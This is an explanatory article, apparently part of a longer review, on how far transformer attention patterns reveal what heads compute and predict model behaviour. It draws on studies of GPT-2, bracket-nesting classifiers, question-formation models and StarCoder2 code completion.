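$$\lVert h_i - v_{i-1} \rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_{j \neq i-1} a_{ij}\,(v_j - v_{i-1}) \Big\rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon\, \max_j \lVert v_j - v_{i-1} \rVert$$

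"Copies from the previous position" is usually an excellent description when $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but it leaves out a lot when $\varepsilon = 0.4$, as in the clearest previous-token head of Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model.

This tells us what the head computes if three more conditions hold. The head must be in the first layer, where $v_{i-1}$ depends only on the previous token and perhaps its position. The pattern must barely depend on content, so that the formula also holds on text nobody has checked. And someone must have read the OV circuit to find out what $v_{i-1}$ is. A head that meets all three conditions is a fixed linear map from nearby tokens (normalisation aside), so there is little left to discover about what it computes. We still wouldn't know whether the rest of the model uses the result.

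The attention pattern of the main head in Redwood Research's bracket classifier is nearly sufficient evidence of what the head computes. The formula for the head's output was the best-supported part of the account of the classifier, but ignoring a little of the head's attention still lowered the loss recovered by seven points.

First-layer patterns can also be evidence that information wasn't copied. If every head in the first layer gives position $j$ almost no weight in row $i$, the layer copies almost nothing from $j$ to $i$, because the MLP can't move information between positions. The two positions still aren't quite independent. If a head would have attended to $j$ had the token there been "twitter", its low weight on $j$ is evidence that the token is something else.

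### What average attention adds

It is hard to judge from a few plots whether a pattern depends on the particular text. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, offer a baseline. For each head, they measure the average attention $W_{st}$ that a token $s$ gives to a token $t$ when both are present, over a large sample of web text. They also average the vector $\mu_t$ that the OV circuit produces from $t$. For a new passage in which no token repeats, the predicted attention and output are

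$$\hat{A}_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}}, \qquad \hat{z}_s = \sum_t \hat{A}_{st}\, \mu_t$$

where the sums cover the tokens in the passage. The prediction ignores word order, and the gap between it and the head's real output shows how much the head is doing that is specific to this text.

They ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by this gap, after averaging each head's output over many passages. Duplicate-token heads ranked near the bottom, including heads 1 and 5 of the first layer, which Yamagiwa and colleagues had also labelled duplicate-token heads. Several previous-token heads also ranked near the bottom, including head 7 of the first layer, which best matched word fragments in Kamoda and colleagues' study.

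A low score is weaker evidence for the previous-token heads. A prediction that ignores word order has no information about which token came last, so it gets these heads badly wrong in any single passage. Their scores are low only because the errors cancel in the average. A low score therefore doesn't show by itself that a head's pattern is predictable on a given input.

Two heads near the top of the ranking show why the conditions above are needed together. Adler and colleagues found that head 2 of layer 1 mainly moves the absolute position of the token it attends to. For this head and four similar ones, 90–99% of the variation in output for a given current token lay in the directions that GPT-2 uses for position. Most people would label head 2 a previous-token head from its plot, because it usually attends to the token just before the current one. Adler and colleagues couldn't work out what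 head 11 of the first layer, which ranked tenth, does, although the first-layer decomposition is available for every head in that layer.

The ranking also separates the two halves of the induction circuit, placing three induction heads in the top twenty and the previous-token heads that feed them near the bottom. Adler and colleagues suggest that the early head has to apply the same rule at every position because it runs before the model has computed what a later head will attend to. If that's right, the early head's behaviour is easier to describe from attention patterns than the later head's. The pattern still doesn't show the early head's purpose, which depends on the later head.

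They also tested whether the average could replace real attention. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, they replaced the output of every head with its prediction wherever the current token was one of the 1,000 most common. For roughly the first 100 training steps this barely changed the loss, which had already fallen by more than three nats (the natural-log unit of loss). After that, the gap between the loss with and without the replacement grew, and it kept growing after induction heads had formed.

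In fully trained models, replacing attention with its average raised the loss on ordinary text by 2.36 nats in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On sequences with planted repeats, the loss rose by 9.19 nats in GPT-2 small and 14.01 in Gemma 2 2B. A trained model as a whole therefore depends heavily on attention that responds to the text, though average attention is useful for finding heads with simple, predictable behaviour.

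### One layer compared with four

If attention patterns are most informative in the first layer, they should be a better guide to a one-layer model than to a deep one. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, tested this on simulated time series, where each variable depends on a few past values and the true links are known. They trained transformers to predict the next values, then tried to recover the links from the trained models, once using attention scores and once using relevance scores, which use gradients to measure how much each input affects the output.

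The links recovered from attention were much more accurate in one-layer models than in four-layer models, and they agreed better with the relevance scores. Attention revealed little about the structure in the four-layer models.

The deep models had learned at least as much as the shallow ones, but their attention no longer showed it. On nonlinear data and data with long delays, relevance scores recovered the links more accurately from deeper models than from shallow ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the change in attention to the way deeper layers mix information from different positions. To check the relevance scores, they changed each input by one standard deviation and found that the effects on the predictions correlated strongly with the scores.

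This is good support for trusting attention more in shallow models, but the comparison is between one-layer models and deep models, so it doesn't cover the first layer of a deep model. That layer's patterns may be just as easy to read, but they can't show which inputs the final prediction depends on, because many later sublayers process the layer's output.

### Predicting a rule from familiar data

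Attention in later layers can still be useful if the goal is only to predict what a model will do. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Victoria Li and colleagues at Harvard University tested whether a model's attention on familiar inputs predicts its behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 round brackets. In training, the strings to accept were all properly nested, and the strings to reject all had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get every answer right either by counting or by checking the nesting. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 new strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, such as "())(". A model that counts accepts these strings, while a model that checks the nesting rejects them.

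The models had one to three layers and two or four heads per layer. They also differed in weight decay (a training setting that keeps weights small), random starting weights and the order of the training data. All were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but on the new ones they ranged from accepting everything to rejecting everything. No one-layer model learned to check the nesting. Of the 90 one-layer models, 61 accepted every new string and 18 classified them by their first bracket.

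The team looked at attention from the end-of-string token, where the model gives its answer. They call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to and including that point. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to all the other brackets. It may favour either group, as these invented weights show:

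| Position in "())(" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening minus closing brackets so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Violation? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Weights that favour violations | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Weights that favour the others | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

*The start and end tokens get the rest of the attention.*

A hierarchical head is one that tracks violations on at least 80% of the relevant strings, meaning those with both violations and non-violations. Nearly all of these heads were of two types:

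- **Violation-detecting heads** always attend more to violations.
- **Sign-matching heads** attend to violations if the last bracket is itself a violation, and to the other brackets if it isn't.

Among models with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type and 8% both. No model had a hierarchical head in its first layer, which makes sense because a first-layer attention score depends only on two tokens and their positions, while a violation depends on every earlier bracket. So these heads fail the first condition for reading a head's function from its pattern.

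Hierarchical heads were nevertheless good predictors of how models treated new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings rejected more than half of the new strings, though only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had such a head. Rejecting more than half is also a lenient standard for "following the nesting rule", since only 28 of all 270 models rejected at least 90%.

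The team also made predictions for models held out from the analysis, and compared the hierarchical-head test with two alternatives:

| Information used | Models held out at random | Models with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

*AUROC; 0.5 is chance. "Unseen settings" means a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the fitting data.*

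The first column overstates the head test's accuracy because it includes one-layer models, which have neither hierarchical heads nor the nesting rule. Even so, the training settings alone predict better than the head test in that column. Attention is more useful in the second column, where the training settings predict barely better than chance.

The statistics in the middle row include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, and none is defined in terms of nesting. They still predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, so an accurate prediction is weak evidence that "tracks violations" is the right description of what the heads do.

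### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

To test whether the heads implement the nesting rule, the team made every head spread its attention evenly and left the rest of the model unchanged. Models with violation-detecting heads became worse at rejecting the new strings, as expected if those heads did the checking. Models with sign-matching heads became better at rejecting them, so although the presence of these heads was correlated with the nesting rule, their attention patterns made the models worse at following it. The team got the same result when they used average patterns instead of even ones, and when they ablated one head at a time, though the single-head effects were smaller.

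This result comes from sorting heads by what they did on the new strings, whereas the predictions used heads sorted by what they did on familiar strings. The two groups differ because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on the new ones. With heads sorted by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to make the models worse at rejecting the new strings. So the heads that suppress the rule do correlate with it, but the heads used for the advance predictions mostly seem to support it. Prediction and mechanism are still separate in these models, but less cleanly than the headline result suggests.

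The ablations also barely affected accuracy on familiar strings, which fell by an average of 0.6%. A researcher who had tested only on those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns didn't matter. Across models, the correlation between the effects of ablation on familiar and new strings was only 0.24.

The team doesn't know why the suppressing heads exist. They are probably not leftovers from early training, because weight decay tends to remove such leftovers but made these heads more common. They may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or they may do something that helps on familiar strings but fails on new ones.

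#### Turning statements into questions

A second experiment used 79 six-layer language models that differed essentially only in their random seeds. The models turned statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same answer as moving the main clause's auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces a question starting with "Doesn't" and the second, one starting with "Does".

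The team looked for heads in the first three layers that gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of their attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. About 76% of those 59 models followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and 85% of the models that followed the rule had such a head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the rule, so guessing that every model did would be right for 67% of them. Finding such a head therefore adds some information about whether a model follows the rule, but not much.

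Ablating these heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. As far as ablation can show, the attention pattern here predicts the behaviour without supporting or suppressing it.

The label on these heads is also less certain than it sounds. In every familiar sentence, the main auxiliary is the first one, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would pass the same test. The attention pattern became evidence for the main-clause rule only after the team compared many models and found a correlation.

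### Prediction and mechanism as separate aims

An attention pattern can therefore be good evidence of what a model will do even when it is poor evidence of how the model does it. One likely reason is that a model that represents nesting somewhere will tend to have heads whose attention reflects it, whether or not the answer depends on those heads. Such a head is useful for predicting whether a bracket model will reject "())(", but someone who removes it to stop the rejection might get the opposite of what they wanted.

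*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* defends prediction as an aim in its own right by comparing interpretability with other sciences. Geneticists found that red hair correlates with a different response to painkillers, which was informative before anyone traced a mechanism. Experiments can also mislead. Editing a single gene may activate a protein that suppresses tumours, and the cells that survive are then disproportionately ones in which this protein doesn't work properly. The experimenter then mistakes an effect of the editing for an effect of the edited gene. The team sees no reason to expect that isolating one mechanism in a highly nonlinear network would be easier.

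*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) supports that worry, showing that common interventions often push a model's internal values outside their natural range. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also activate normally dormant pathways, as in Makelov and colleagues' toy network.

The team's position is a form of instrumentalism, the view in philosophy of science that the purpose of a theory is to predict observations, whether or not the things it describes are real. On this view, "the model represents nesting" is a good description if it predicts what the model does, even if nobody can find the component that checks the nesting.

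One objection is that the correlation holds across a population of models, while people usually care about a single model. A geneticist can study thousands of people and apply the result to the next patient because the patient belongs to the same population. But nobody trains hundreds of copies of a frontier model with different seeds, and a correlation among three-layer bracket classifiers is very weak evidence about a vastly larger model trained on different data. The drop from 0.85 to 0.73 suggests that predictions can weaken even when only the depth or weight decay is new.

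The team accepts much of this. They expect the approach to be harder to apply in larger models, where any single head matters less, and outside synthetic tasks, where researchers don't know in advance which rules a model might follow. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise calls detecting failures on unfamiliar data a significant challenge for current interpretability.

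A claimed mechanism has the advantage that researchers can test it on a single model, using ablation and patching. It should also help them predict the model's behaviour. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, proposes testing a claimed mechanism on inputs that preserve it but break any shortcuts the model might be using instead. A correct claim should still predict the model's behaviour on these inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points to evidence that finding the internal variables that cause a behaviour helps predict how a model handles variants of the task. Identifying a mechanism and predicting behaviour are different aims, but researchers should be suspicious of a mechanism that fails to predict anything new.

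### Predicting whether generated code is correct

Another way around the population problem is to look for correlations across many inputs to the same model. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu et al., 2026) uses this approach to test whether attention patterns alone can predict when a model will make a mistake. It studies StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters.

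The models filled in missing pieces of real Java files, such as a variable name, a number or a closing bracket. The researchers treated each attention pattern as an image and trained a vision model to compress it. They then grouped each head's patterns into clusters and represented each prediction by the largest model as a list of 1,920 cluster labels, one per head. A classifier used this list to predict whether the model's next token was correct.

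It was right between 55% and 70% of the time, depending on the task. Half of the examples were correct, so a coin toss would score 50%. Accuracy was between 55% and 60% for variable names, strings and true-or-false values. The best result, just over 70%, was for predicting the end of a line with the 15-billion-parameter model.

This is a weak signal. At 57%, the classifier is only seven percentage points better than a coin toss, and even at 70% it is wrong about three times in ten. To be useful as a warning, it would also have to provide information beyond the probability the model gives its chosen token, which is much easier to obtain. The result does show that the patterns contain some information about correctness in realistic code. They may contain more than the classifier could use, because reducing a whole pattern to one cluster label discards most of it.

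The researchers also switched off the heads that mattered most to the classifier. For the end-of-line task, removing a small number of them produced a net gain of up to 271 correct answers out of 2,000. But accuracy could improve whether the removed heads had patterns associated with correct answers or with mistakes. After a few hundred heads had been removed, the model got nothing right. As in the bracket models, a pattern's association with correct answers was a poor predictor of what removing the head would do. Katzy and colleagues present their method as a way to choose which heads to study in more detail using few resources, and say that it finds patterns without explaining them.
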